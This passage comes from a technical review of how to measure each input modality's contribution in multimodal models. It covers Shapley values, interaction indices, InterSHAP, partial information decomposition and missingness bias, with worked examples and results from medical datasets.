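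Still, as their remark suggests, two tests can be redundant on average across a population without being interchangeable for a particular patient. If $X_1$ is 0 and $X_2$ is 1, only $X_1$ settles the outcome, so $X_2$ could not have replaced it in that case.

Researchers have also not agreed on how to define the parts, as *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) notes. When the inputs are two independent bits and the outcome consists of both, Williams and Beer's original measure finds no unique information, even though each input reveals a different half of the outcome. It counts one bit of information as redundant and one as synergistic. This seems a good reason to prefer the later definition.

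The decomposition also shows how contribution scores relate to complementarity. Suppose the value function is mutual information. The solo score of $X_1$ is then $R + U_1$, and its leave-one-out score is $U_1 + S$, an identity that *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023) also sets out. With two modalities, the Shapley value is the average of these:

$$\phi_1 = U_1 + \frac{R + S}{2}$$

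Two modalities are complementary when both leave-one-out scores are positive, since the score for $X_1$ is $U_1 + S$, the information $X_1$ adds to what $X_2$ already provides. The Shapley value gives a bit of redundancy the same credit as a bit of synergy, so a high value can come from either.

### Three models with the same Shapley values

The same problem arises with ordinary performance scores. The table compares the earlier example, in which A and B overlapped, with two other models. In all three, C adds 2 regardless of which other modalities are present, and the full set scores 10.

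| | Redundant | Independent | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A alone (and of B alone) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Value of A and B together | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Value of A, B and C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley values of A, B and C | 4, 4, 2 | 4, 4, 2 | 4, 4, 2 |
| A's leave-one-out score | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A's leave-one-out score minus its solo score | −4 | 0 | +4 |

The two models cannot be told apart by their Shapley values alone. In the synergistic model, A contributes 2 if it is added before B and 6 if it is added after. In the redundant model these amounts are reversed, so A's average contribution, which is its Shapley value, is 4 in both.

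Comparing a modality's solo and leave-one-out scores shows whether it overlaps with the other modalities or complements them. It overlaps if it adds less to the others than it contributes alone, and complements them if it adds more. For six modalities, this comparison takes 14 evaluations of the value function, whereas exact Shapley values take 64.

However, a gap of zero doesn't prove that two modalities are independent, because redundancy and synergy can cancel. Suppose each modality contains two bits. The first bit is the same in both modalities, and the outcome consists of that shared bit plus the XOR of the two second bits. Each modality alone provides one bit about the outcome, and together they provide two. The values are the same when the outcome consists of two independent bits and each modality reveals one of them. The first case has one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, while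 the second has only unique information. Their value functions are identical, so every score calculated from those functions is too. Liang and colleagues make the same criticism of older measures that report only the difference between redundancy and synergy.

In both cases each modality adds one bit to the other, so the leave-one-out scores correctly show that the modalities are complementary, but not which kind of complementarity it is.

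### The interaction index and InterSHAP

With three or more modalities, the gap for A combines its interactions with all the others. A might overlap with B and need C, and the gap could still be zero. The Shapley interaction index separates the pairs. For modalities $i$ and $j$ it is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

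The bracket is the joint effect of $i$ and $j$ minus the sum of their separate effects when the modalities in $S$ are already present. The index averages this difference over the possible sets $S$. For A and B, the index is −4, 0 and +4 in the three models above. In general, a modality's leave-one-out score minus its solo score equals the sum of its interaction indices with all the other modalities.

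In *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) turn the index into a percentage called InterSHAP. They calculate the interactions in a model's output for each patient and subtract them from the Shapley values, which leaves the effect of each modality on its own. Then they average each term over the patients, take absolute values, and divide the interactions by the total.

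Taking absolute values discards the sign that distinguishes redundancy from synergy. InterSHAP would be 0% for the independent model above, 40% for the synergistic one and 22% for the redundant one. A high percentage therefore shows that the model's output is not a simple sum of separate effects, but it does not show that the modalities are complementary.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on synthetic datasets of 20,000 examples, in which they controlled where the information was. They also compared it with EMAP, which Jack Hessel and Lillian Lee introduced in 2020. EMAP replaces a model's predictions with the closest predictions that add up a separate effect for each modality. It calculates these by pairing each example's input in one modality with every example's input in the other, running the model on the pairs, and averaging the outputs. If the additive predictions are just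 as accurate, the interactions weren't helping. The last column gives the loss in F1, a measure of classification performance, when they replaced a trained network's predictions with the additive ones.

| Synthetic dataset | InterSHAP | F1 points lost without interactions |
|---|---|---|
| All information in one modality | 0.2% | 0 |
| XOR across modalities | 98.0% | 43.5 |
| Same information in both modalities | 38.6% | 1.8 |
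| No information about the outcome | 57.8% | 0.6 |

InterSHAP works well in the first two rows. The third row confirms that redundant data can produce a substantial score. In the last row there was nothing to learn, yet more than half of the network's behaviour came from interactions. Wenderoth and colleagues take this as evidence that InterSHAP does not depend on performance, which is useful for debugging a model. But it also means InterSHAP can't show whether an interaction improves performance, whereas EMAP can.

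The results are harder to interpret with more modalities. On the XOR-type data, InterSHAP fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. The networks also learned the task less well, and the datasets with more modalities contained less synergy, because two 1s in different modalities were already enough to exclude a positive label. Wenderoth and colleagues can't rule out that the index, which considers modalities in pairs, misses part of a more complex interaction.

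In the medical experiments, interactions between modalities were mostly small. For a network that identified four types of blood progenitor cell from RNA and protein measurements, InterSHAP averaged 1.9% with early fusion and 0.4% with late fusion. But for B-lymphocyte progenitors, which made up only 97 of the 7,132 cells, interactions accounted for most of the rise in the predicted probability from 0.007 to 0.529. In intensive care data, which combined hourly measurements with fixed facts such as age, InterSHAP was 11% to 12% for predicting mortality and 1% to 7% for predicting a group of diagnoses.

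*MultiSHAP* (2025) applies the same idea at a finer scale, to pairs of image patches and words. It keeps the sign of each pair's score, so it can distinguish whether the patch and the word reinforce or suppress each other. Amit and colleagues object that the sampling it requires takes a lot of computation.

### Additive models and complementary information

Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, used InterSHAP to question the common assumption that a multimodal model beats single-modality models by learning patterns across modalities. They trained four fusion networks on tissue slides and RNA measurements from 575 people with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Slides accounted for about 40% of the model's behaviour, RNA for about 55%, and interactions for only 3% to 5%. The weakest network, with a C-index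 of 0.64, had the highest interaction share. One of the strongest, with a C-index of 0.82, multiplied its representations of the two modalities together and still had an interaction share of only 3.7%.

They conclude that the improvement came from adding complementary signals and not from synergy. The claim about synergy is well supported, at least for interactions that arise after each modality has been encoded. However, the printed formula would give a pure XOR an interaction share of 33%, whereas they report 99.7% in an XOR test, so their code presumably follows the original definition. The share also rose from 3.0% to 12.1% in one network when they used zeros instead of average values as the substitute.

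The first half of that claim doesn't follow from a low interaction share. Suppose the slides and the RNA produced identical risk scores and the model averaged them. The interaction would be zero, and each modality would get half the credit, even though either could replace the other. When the value function is a model's output, redundancy in the data may not appear as a negative interaction. The better evidence for complementarity in the glioma study is that all four networks outperformed the single-modality baselines.

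Other researchers draw stronger conclusions from InterSHAP. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a new training objective raised InterSHAP from 5.78% to 7.32% on a humour-detection dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on MIMIC hospital data. The paper calls this strong evidence of "richer cross-modal complementary interactions". InterSHAP can't establish that, because it ignores both the sign of an interaction and whether the prediction is correct. *MSCR* (2026), which also uses InterSHAP to compare training methods, adds a count of how often the multimodal model is right when single-modality predictions are wrong. That count is more direct evidence of whether the modalities help each other.

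### Synergy that a model fails to learn

A model may not use the complementary information in its data. Partial information decomposition describes the data when $Y$ is the real outcome and the model when $Y$ is the model's prediction, and the two results can differ.

Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026), in *SynIB*, built a dataset in which one modality alone determined the label in 45% of the examples, and both modalities carried the answer redundantly in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, the synergistic examples, the label was an XOR of the two. An ordinary fusion network reached 94.4% accuracy on new examples overall but only 50.1% on the synergistic ones, no better than guessing.

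The network's error on the synergistic examples in the training data fell to zero while its error on new ones rose, so it had memorised the answers instead of learning the rule. Kontras and colleagues found no sign here that easier signals interfered with synergistic ones during training, as many researchers suspect they do. A network that has memorised combinations of inputs may well have a high InterSHAP interaction score, as the network trained on uninformative data did.

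Their remedy, SynIB, penalises the model at each training step for making confident predictions when one modality is corrupted. Corrupting randomly chosen features raised accuracy on new synergistic examples to 87%, and using a second network that learned which features to corrupt raised it to 89%.

Real datasets don't come with labels for synergy, so Kontras and colleagues looked at test examples that every single-modality model got wrong. These made up 26.5% of a dataset of hateful memes and 12.7% of one for detecting sarcasm. SynIB improved accuracy on these subsets by 3.0 and 7.8 percentage points over the best alternative. The subsets are only a rough guide to synergy, because they also include mislabelled examples and ones that are simply hard. For a cleaner test, the researchers took video clips, replaced the voice with one expressing a conflicting emotion, and labelled the result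 "ironic". On one version of this dataset, SynIB raised the F1 for irony from 17.6 to 21.7, which is still low.

SynIB trains a model to make uncertain predictions when a modality is missing, whereas modality dropout trains it to predict well without that modality. Both aims can be sensible, but they conflict. Losing either modality removes the synergistic information, along with any information unique to the lost modality. Only redundant information remains, so if a model fully compensates for a missing input, that input was redundant, at least for that prediction.

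### Clinical scales and PET scans in Alzheimer's prediction

Bai and colleagues calculated Shapley values and interaction indices for their proposed model, Lluna, on the ADNI task described earlier. Their value function is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true outcome, compared with a fifty-fifty guess. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

Clinical scales contributed +0.231 nats on average, PET +0.178 and MRI +0.094. The total of 0.503 nats is equivalent to raising the probability of the true outcome from 50% to about 83%. But the interaction between clinical scales and PET averaged −0.174 nats, meaning that together they helped less than the sum of their separate effects. This interaction was positive for only 22% of the test patients. MRI's average interactions were much weaker, at −0.002 nats with clinical scales and −0.049 with PET.

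The natural explanation for the negative interaction is that cognitive decline and amyloid give overlapping warnings of dementia, but the choice of value function could also produce some of it. Only 10 of the 50 test patients developed dementia, whereas the reference probability with no inputs is 50%. A model could assign every patient a 20% risk as soon as it received any input, whatever the input was. The first modality added would then gain 0.19 nats, and the others would add nothing. Every pair would have an interaction of about −0.10 nats, even if no modality contained any information about individual patients.

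If the true outcome for a patient starts at a probability of 50%, all the modalities together can add at most 0.69 nats, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Suppose two independent pieces of evidence would each raise that probability from 50% to 90%. Together they would raise it to 98.8%, which gives an interaction of −0.49 nats. In log-odds, their interaction would be exactly zero. So a negative interaction between strong modalities is partly a consequence of the scale.

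The negative interaction also doesn't mean that PET is dispensable. Averaged over five training runs, Lluna's balanced accuracy was 88.0% with all three inputs, 78.8% without PET, and 89.8% without the clinical scales. By this measure, PET supplied something that the other inputs could not, while the clinical scales, which had the highest Shapley value, did not. The comparison is loose because the Shapley values come from a single trained model and use a different value function, and there were only 50 patients. But positive Shapley values for both modalities don't show whether each one adds something to the other.

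### A score based on unique information

Amit and colleagues propose a contribution score that uses partial information decomposition directly. They group a model's internal representations into clusters, estimate the four parts of the information that the text and image representations provide about the output, and define the contribution of modality $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{U_i}{U_1 + U_2}$$

Redundant information can no longer inflate a modality's importance under this score, and computing it doesn't require removing inputs, so there is no need to choose a substitute for them. Amit and colleagues describe it as the first contribution metric to capture both the separate effects of modalities and their interactions, but its formula includes neither redundancy nor synergy. If 90% of the information is synergistic, the score depends entirely on how the unique part of the other 10% is divided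 between the modalities.

For XOR, AND and two identical modalities, neither modality has any unique information, so the score is zero divided by zero. In practice, an estimate of unique information will rarely be exactly zero, so the formula will still return a percentage, but that percentage will be a ratio of two estimation errors.

This seems to have happened in their own validation. They generated two independent variables with the same distribution, set the output to their sum or their product, and reported that each input contributed about 50%, as expected. But in both tests the two inputs relate to the output in exactly the same way, so, as with AND, neither has any unique information and the exact score is undefined. The 50% figures presumably come from small errors of similar size for the two inputs.

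Their printed examples for an image-and-text model also don't match the formula. For the question "Who is wearing the dress?", they give unique information of 0.28 for the text and 0.86 for the image. The formula would make the text's share 24%, but the reported share is 57%. In the other three examples with complete figures, the formula also gives the larger share to the modality with the lower reported score.

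Reporting the four parts separately would avoid the division by zero and keep synergy visible. Amit and colleagues do this in comparing the layers of the model SmolVLM, where synergy ranged from 0.25 to 0.48 bits and unique text information from 0.57 to 0.85 bits. The estimates still depend on how the modalities are represented. Liang and colleagues found that describing the same points by distance and angle, instead of horizontal and vertical position, changed how much of the information was redundant, unique or synergistic.

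## How do the scores change when modalities are removed one at a time?

Researchers often remove a model's inputs one at a time and track how the scores of the remaining inputs change. If the Shapley value for cognitive tests rises when PET is removed, that is evidence that the two modalities overlap, not that the tests complement PET and are making up for its absence.

This is easiest to see if removal is perfect, meaning that the model loses the information in a modality and nothing else changes. (Real substitutes can distort predictions, as the next section explains.)

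### Removing A from the three models

A, B and C had Shapley values of 4, 4 and 2 in all three models of the previous section (redundant, independent and synergistic). When A is missing, C's score stays at 2 because C always adds 2. B's score rises to 6 in the redundant model, stays at 4 in the independent one and falls to 2 in the synergistic one.

In the redundant model, B adds 2 in the half of the orders where A comes first and 6 in the other half, so its average was 4. Without A, B always adds 6. In the synergistic model, B adds 6 when A comes first and 2 when it doesn't, so removing A lowers B's score to 2.

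The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let $p$ be B's score when A is always present and $q$ its score when A is always absent. *Technical Note* (2020), which sets out the properties of the interaction index, gives $p - q$ as the interaction $I_{AB}$. If modalities interact only in pairs, B's ordinary Shapley value is halfway between $p$ and $q$, so removing A changes it by

$$q - \frac{p+q}{2} = -\frac{p-q}{2} = -\frac{I_{AB}}{2}$$

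B's score therefore rises when the interaction is negative and falls when it is positive. A fall in B's score thus indicates synergistic inputs, which is the opposite of how it is usually read.

However, a rise in B's score doesn't prove that B can fully replace A. In the redundant model, A still adds 2 that B and C cannot supply. The rise also doesn't show that the model has adapted. If the model is fixed, the original calculation already included the values of the subsets without A, and the new scores use only those values. With six modalities, the 64 subset values used to calculate the original Shapley values are also enough to calculate the scores for every pattern of removal.

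Removing modality A changes B's Shapley value by exactly as much as removing B changes A's. Roger Myerson proved this property, called balanced contributions, in 1980. Shapley values therefore cannot show that B compensates for A while A does not compensate for B. If a chart shows such an asymmetry, it must have another cause, such as converting the scores to percentages.

### Interactions among three or more modalities

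The rule assumes that there are only pairwise interactions, a condition that *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) calls 2-additivity. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, give a formula for the general case. It uses the dividend $\Delta(T)$ of a set of modalities $T$, which is the value that the set creates beyond what its smaller subsets already account for. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of the set. When A leaves, every dividend that requires A disappears, and B loses its share of the ones they had in common:

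$$\text{change in B's score} = -\sum_{T \supseteq \{A,B\}} \frac{\Delta(T)}{|T|}$$

With only pairwise interactions, this is again $-\Delta(\{A,B\})/2$. Kępczyński and Skibski call the sum, without the minus sign, the Intersection Shapley value. They describe two players with a large positive value as overlapping because both receive credit for the same joint product, so "overlapping" here means synergy, not redundancy.

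Interactions among three or more modalities can make the simple rule inaccurate. Suppose three modalities are identical, and any one of them gives the full value of 6. Each has a Shapley value of 2, which rises to 3 when one of the others is removed. The interaction index for each pair is −3, so the rule would predict a rise to 3.5. The rule can also get the direction wrong. If combining all three modalities added 7 to the value in the redundant model above, the interaction between A and B would be −0.5, so the rule would predict that removing A raises B's score, but the score would fall by 0.33. Comparing B's score with A always present and A always absent avoids this problem, because the difference equals the interaction index regardless of the other interactions.

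### What the rule predicts for real models

Bai and colleagues found an interaction of −0.174 nats between clinical scales and PET for Lluna in the Alzheimer's data. If there is no three-way interaction, removing the clinical scales would raise PET's score from 0.178 to 0.265 nats. This increase would come from the negative interaction, though a researcher could easily describe it as PET compensating for the missing scales. Some of the interaction may come from the choice of value function.

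Another of the eight datasets, a set of questions about videos with sound, gives the opposite result. It has only two modalities, so the rule is exact. Vision had a score of 0.080 nats and an interaction of +0.160 with audio. Removing audio would therefore reduce vision's score to about zero, which means vision was useful to this model only in combination with audio.

Across the eight datasets, 15 of the 25 pairs of inputs had negative average interactions. Scores should therefore often rise when an input is removed, even in models that have learned nothing specific about missing data.

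*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports that its MRI and PET scores were highly correlated, and says that this lowered their Shapley-based scores because each modality adds little once the other is present. One could test this explanation by removing PET, which should raise MRI's Shapley-based score if the explanation is correct.

### Why percentages rise anyway

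Converting the scores to percentages hides the difference between the three models:

| After removing A | Redundant | Independent | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | 10 → 8 | 10 → 6 | 10 → 4 |
| B's score | 4 → 6 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 2 |
| B's share | 40% → 75% | 40% → 67% | 40% → 50% |
| C's score | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| C's share | 20% → 25% | 20% → 33% | 20% → 50% |

When A is removed, B's share rises in all three models, even in the synergistic one, where its score halves. C's share also rises, although its contribution never changes, and it rises most in the synergistic model because losing A does the most damage there and leaves the smallest total to divide.

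Reporting scores as percentages can make players look more important even when their contributions have fallen. In a worked example by Kępczyński and Skibski, three players have Shapley values of 12, 6 and 12. When the first leaves, the second player's value falls from 6 to 3 and the third's from 12 to 4, but their shares of the total rise from 20% to 43% and from 40% to 57%.

The same thing would happen to MRI in the Alzheimer's data. By the pairwise rule, removing the clinical scales would raise MRI's score only from 0.094 to 0.095 nats but increase its share from 19% to 26%.

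Several of the methods described earlier build in this effect. The occlusion shares of Gapp and colleagues always add up to 1, and Hooman and colleagues rescale their route weights after masking a modality. Masking the notes disables six of the ten routes. If every route started at 10%, the remaining four would rise to 25% each, even if the model had no ability to compensate.

When only one modality is left, its attribution share is 100% by definition, however badly the model uses it. Bai and colleagues compared seven ways of combining models against fixed single-modality models. The average advantage of combining models shrank in all eight datasets as inputs went missing. In six datasets, the single-modality model did better on average once only one modality remained.

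### Averaging over patients

When missingness means that more patients lack a modality, a curve can slope even though no individual patient's score changes gradually. Suppose a randomly chosen fraction $r$ of patients lack A. The average score of B is

$$\bar{\phi}_B(r) = (1-r)\,\phi_B(\text{with A}) + r\,\phi_B(\text{without A})$$

In the redundant model, B's average score is $4 + 2r$, where $r$ is the fraction of patients who lack A. When half the patients lack A, the average is 5, although B scores 4 for every patient who has A and 6 for every patient who doesn't. The average rises with $r$ because more patients lack A, not because the model gradually shifts its reliance to B. Apart from sampling noise, the scores at $r = 0$ and $r = 1$ determine every average in between.

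A's average score falls from 4 to 0 if the average includes a zero for each patient who lacks A. This doesn't mean that A is becoming less useful for the patients who have it.

Averaging over removal patterns has the same effect. Kamalov masked every combination of four costly modalities. PET is present in three-quarters of the patterns with one modality missing, half of those with two missing, a quarter of those with three missing, and none with all four missing. Its average score across patterns would therefore fall in equal steps even if its score stayed the same whenever it was present.

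The straight-line formula doesn't apply to the C-index, because the C-index is calculated from pairs of patients. If a fraction $r$ of patients lack a CT scan, a fraction $2r(1-r)$ of the pairs are mixed, with a scan for only one of the two patients. Mixed pairs are most common when 50% of patients lack a scan, so the dip in the lung cancer study should come at that point if mixed pairs alone caused it. It came at 75%, which would fit if the model also ranks patients without scans less accurately than it ranks patients with them.

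Curves for different modalities may not be comparable, because some modalities are available for far fewer patients than others. In *Handling missing modalities in multimodal survival prediction for non-small cell lung cancer*, only 60 of the 179 patients had tissue slides, while 97.2% had a CT scan. Masking slides can directly affect only a third of the patients, so the curve for slides could be flatter even if slides matter just as much for the patients who have them.

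### The order of removal

The order of removal also affects which modality looks important. In the redundant model, removing A first lowers the total from 10 to 8, and then removing B lowers it to 2. This makes A seem nearly dispensable and B essential, but removing B first leads to the opposite conclusion. In the synergistic model, the first removal lowers the total by 6 and the second by only 2.

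Similarly, in the redundant model, whichever of A and B is removed first has a score of 4 at that point, and the other then has a score of 6. Kępczyński and Skibski prove that the sum of these scores does not depend on the order of removal. The sum is 10 in the redundant model, 8 in the independent one and 6 in the synergistic one, so it distinguishes the three models, unlike the original Shapley values.

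The curve for a modality that stays until the end always starts at its Shapley value and ends at its solo score. The order in which the other modalities are removed affects only the scores in between.

In the redundant model, no single importance value for A can describe both the loss of 2 when B is available and the loss of 6 when it isn't. This is a problem for methods that give each modality only one value. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues, for example, calculate one normalised importance per modality, averaged over patients, and use it to adjust a prediction's confidence when modalities are missing.

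### Different patients at each level

When researchers compare patients who lack different numbers of modalities, both the patients and the inputs differ. Among the 456 participants with missing data in Kamalov's study, 211 lacked only PET, 59 lacked only spinal fluid and 166 lacked both. A curve from one missing modality to two would mostly compare people missing only PET with people missing both PET and spinal fluid. All the participants with complete data came from later phases of ADNI, so a difference between them and the others could reflect when they joined.

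Choi and colleagues simulated how much this kind of selection can distort a modality's apparent value. They generated two random bits and used their XOR as the outcome, so neither bit alone was informative. They then hid the second bit in 80% of the cases where the first was 1 and 20% of the cases where it was 0. In the complete cases, the first bit was usually 0, so the outcome usually equaled the second bit. Although the rule that produced the outcome hadn't changed, the AUROC of the second bit alone rose from 0.49 to 0.80, and the estimated synergistic information fell from 0.99 to 0.62 bits.

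To correct for this, they give more weight to complete records from the kinds of patients whose records are usually incomplete. This brought the estimates back to 0.49 and 0.96. The correction requires that the recorded data explain why other data are missing, and that every kind of patient have some chance of a complete record.

They also applied it to detecting structural heart disease in 98,397 patients with electrocardiograms, of whom only 12,587 had chest X-rays. The correction lowered the share of information unique to the X-rays from about 5% to 1.8%, but the absolute amount was 0.01 both times, to two decimal places. The share fell mainly because the estimate of redundant information rose from 0.10 to 0.48. The corrected result still suggests that X-rays add little, but the drop in share is not evidence that their unique information shrank.

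### Retraining at each level

Testing on the same patients doesn't isolate the effect of removing a modality if the model also changes. *Multimodal Attention-based Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2022) compared combinations of modalities on "the same exact patients", but tuned a separate model for each combination. The single-modality models also used a different form of attention. Performance dropped without the clinical data, which the paper called a "catalyst" that helps the model interpret the other modalities. That would be synergy, but the drop alone can't establish it, because clinical data could also contribute independent information.

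With retraining, B's score might also rise because the new model has learned to extract information from B that the original ignored.

A training procedure can also let a model learn from inputs that are later treated as missing. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, point out that users of the public code for one method, IMDer, are instructed to start from a model trained on complete data and then fine-tune it on the same dataset with modalities missing. In their own comparison, Rheude and colleagues prevent this by choosing which entries are missing before training and keeping them fixed.

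### What a removal plot needs to report

A plot of contribution scores should show the absolute scores and their total. If modality B's share rises from 40% to 75%, readers need to know whether B's score rose or the total shrank.

An evaluation should also show each removal pattern separately. Bui and colleagues do this for prediction error, using an echocardiogram, an electrocardiogram and a simulated set of laboratory values. Removing the echocardiogram raised the average error by 3.8, compared with 0.9 for the electrocardiogram and 0.7 for the laboratory values. The average of these increases, 1.8, is not close to any of the three. Results for every pair and every single modality also show overlap between the echocardiogram and the electrocardiogram. Adding the echocardiogram reduced the error by about 5.1 when the model had only the laboratory values, but by only 3.8 when it also had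 the electrocardiogram.

The missing rate on the horizontal axis can mean different things. In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026), a 40% rate means that each damaged modality loses a continuous stretch covering 40% of its length. The study tests all seven combinations of text, audio and video at three rates, which gives 21 conditions. In the experiments of Rheude and colleagues, a 15% rate with three modalities means that 15% of the samples lack one modality and another 15% lack two, so 30% are incomplete.

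The same patients should appear at every level, and the caption should indicate whether the model was fixed or retrained. Kamalov keeps the patients the same by masking all fifteen combinations in the same 307 people and analysing the naturally incomplete records separately. The trained models stay the same across the fifteen patterns within each cross-validation split, so changes in the scores can't be explained by different patients or retraining.

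## How much of a change in the scores comes from the way inputs are masked?

Masking an input can change a model's prediction both by removing information and by giving the model a substitute unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call the second effect missingness bias. A contribution score includes both effects, so the score alone can't show how large each one is.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% risk of dementia with all inputs, and the best estimate without the PET scan would be 35%. A researcher replaces the PET data with zeros, which never occurred in training, and the predicted risk falls to 15%. PET's leave-one-out score for this patient is then 25 percentage points, of which 5 reflect the lost information and 20 come from the use of zeros.

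### Masked patches and masked modalities

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of photographs and gave the masked images to a ResNet trained to recognise objects. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because of the pattern of black squares. The predictions often changed even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, so lost information can't be the main cause.

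A vision transformer (ViT) turns each image patch into a token, so Jain and colleagues could drop the tokens instead of blacking out the patches. The ViT kept its original prediction for most images even with large parts missing. When the prediction changed, it tended to move to a related class, for example from flatworm to sea slug.

The bias also affected explanations. LIME scores regions of an image by masking them in many combinations. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight colours for filling the masked regions, and the top-ranked regions agreed across colours little better than randomly chosen regions would.

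Masking a whole modality can have the same effect. *Malformer* (2026) presents a malware detector that represents each program as an image, text, a graph and audio. Replacing the image with all zeros or all ones heavily skewed the predictions, possibly because the detector had learned to use padding in the images as a sign of program size. Setting the image encoder's output to zero instead, which resembles the random dropout used in training, lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 97.9%.

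Using the same substitute throughout a study doesn't remove the bias. *Dr. SHAP-AV* argues that its consistent use of zeros ensures that trends in the scores reflect real differences in how models use sound and video. But zeros may disrupt one model more than another, or disrupt the same model more when they replace clean sound than when they replace noisy sound, and some of the trend would then come from the zeros.

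Repeating the analysis with another substitute for the masked input is a better check. *Regularizing modality contribution drift in multimodal continual learning* (2026) measures how contributions shift as a model learns new tasks. For one training method, the drift score was 0.288 with zeros and 0.307 with an average representation, so the choice of substitute made little difference. Still, two substitutes can give similar scores because both are unfamiliar to the model in the same way.

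A model can also do badly without a modality for reasons unrelated to the substitute. Sui and colleagues found that text-and-image models did worse without images than text-only models did. They link this to dependencies between modalities that the models learned in training. Removing the image lowered F1 by 4.7 points on average, and generally by more in models that relate text and image by attention. A model that always had images in training may never have learned to make full use of the text.

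### Measuring the bias

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) measured the bias on eight medical datasets and proposed a correction called MCal. The datasets cover brain MRI, chest X-rays, breast tissue slides, two sets of medical exam questions and three tables of patient data. They blacked out up to 15/16 of each image, and replaced up to 90% of the words in each question with a placeholder and up to 90% of the values in each table with averages. None of these tests removed a whole modality.

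They compare how often the model predicts each class with masked and with complete inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{masked}}(c)}{p_{\text{complete}}(c)}$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of patients for whom the model predicts class $c$. The bias is zero if masking leaves every share unchanged. The table gives average results for two of the datasets.

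| Method | Chest X-rays | Breast cancer table |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Averages as the substitute | 0.097 | 0.144 |
| Built-in support for missing inputs | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| Retraining on masked inputs | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| MCal | 0.009 | 0.00002 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining had the lowest on brain MRI. For the breast cancer table, the paper lists the average as the substitute in both of the first two rows, so it is unclear why the two rows differ.

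This measure can be well above zero even for an ideal model. In Kamalov's complete group, 91 of 307 people developed dementia. Suppose a model identifies all 91 with complete data. With no data, it can do no better than give everyone a 30% risk, so it always predicts "no dementia". The share of people with that prediction rises from 70% to 100%, and the measure is $\ln(307/216) = 0.35$, which is higher than the original chest X-ray model's 0.170.

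Some of the bias in the table may therefore be a legitimate response to missing information. The retrained model, which learned to predict from masked X-rays, has a bias of only 0.027, so this rough comparison suggests that most of the original model's 0.170 is probably an artefact. The results of Jain and colleagues are also hard to explain as a legitimate response, because half a photo of a flatworm contains no evidence for predicting a crossword puzzle.

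The measure can also miss real distortion. If masking switched the predictions for ten patients from "tumour" to "healthy" and for ten others from "healthy" to "tumour", the shares would stay the same and the bias would be zero.

Average predicted probabilities are a fairer test than predicted classes. An ideal model's average predicted risk in Kamalov's group would be 30% with any set of inputs, because missing information makes individual predictions less extreme without changing their average. If the average changes when researchers mask inputs at random, the substitute for the masked inputs is distorting the predictions. An unchanged average doesn't rule out distortion, since errors can cancel out.

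### Separating lost information from distortion

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, separate the two effects exactly for one value function. They define the value of a subset as the improvement in the model's average log loss (a penalty for giving the true outcome a low probability) compared with masking everything. They prove that

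$$v(S) = \text{baseline bias} + \text{information} - \text{calibration error}$$

The information is what one can learn about the outcome from the model's predictions from $S$. The calibration error is the gap between those predictions and the actual frequencies of the outcome, and the baseline bias is the same gap for the prediction with every input masked.

For example, suppose 30% of patients develop dementia, but the model predicts 60% for everyone when all inputs are masked. The baseline bias is then 0.18 nats. If adding a modality with no information about individual patients brought the prediction back to 30%, that modality would have a value of 0.18 nats, entirely from undoing the effect of the substitutes.

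Decker and colleagues found large calibration errors when they masked different fractions of the inputs. The largest error per model ranged from 0.01 to 0.86 for networks trained on tables and from 0.04 to 0.42 for image classifiers. For comparison, an input can provide at most 0.69 nats of information about a yes-or-no outcome.

### Why curves over missingness are especially exposed

Sridhar and colleagues found that the severity of the bias correlated strongly with the fraction of inputs removed. Decker and colleagues found that calibration error on tabular data tended to increase with the fraction masked, but a ResNet-50 image classifier had its largest calibration errors at low fractions. A change in the bias can therefore make scores rise or fall as more inputs go missing.

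Suppose modalities A and B are independent, and each adds 4 points of accuracy above chance. The values that replace masked inputs do no harm when one modality is missing, but when both are missing, accuracy falls 2 points below chance. B then adds 4 points when A is present and 6 when A is absent, so its Shapley value is 5. When A is removed, B's score rises to 6 because of the replacement values, but it would also rise if A and B carried overlapping information.

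The opposite pattern is also possible. If the substitutes lower performance by 1 point when exactly one modality is missing but have no effect when both are, B's score falls from 4 to 3 when A is removed. This looks like synergy, although the modalities are still independent.

### Can recalibration hide a real loss?

MCal keeps the trained model fixed and corrects its outputs. If $z$ is the list of scores that the model gives to the classes, before converting them to probabilities, the corrected scores are

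$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

Sridhar and colleagues choose $W$ and $b$ so that predictions from masked inputs match the classes that the model predicts from complete inputs. They fit a separate correction for each fraction of the input masked, which takes only seconds. MCal usually did worse than retraining when it used a single correction for all fractions.

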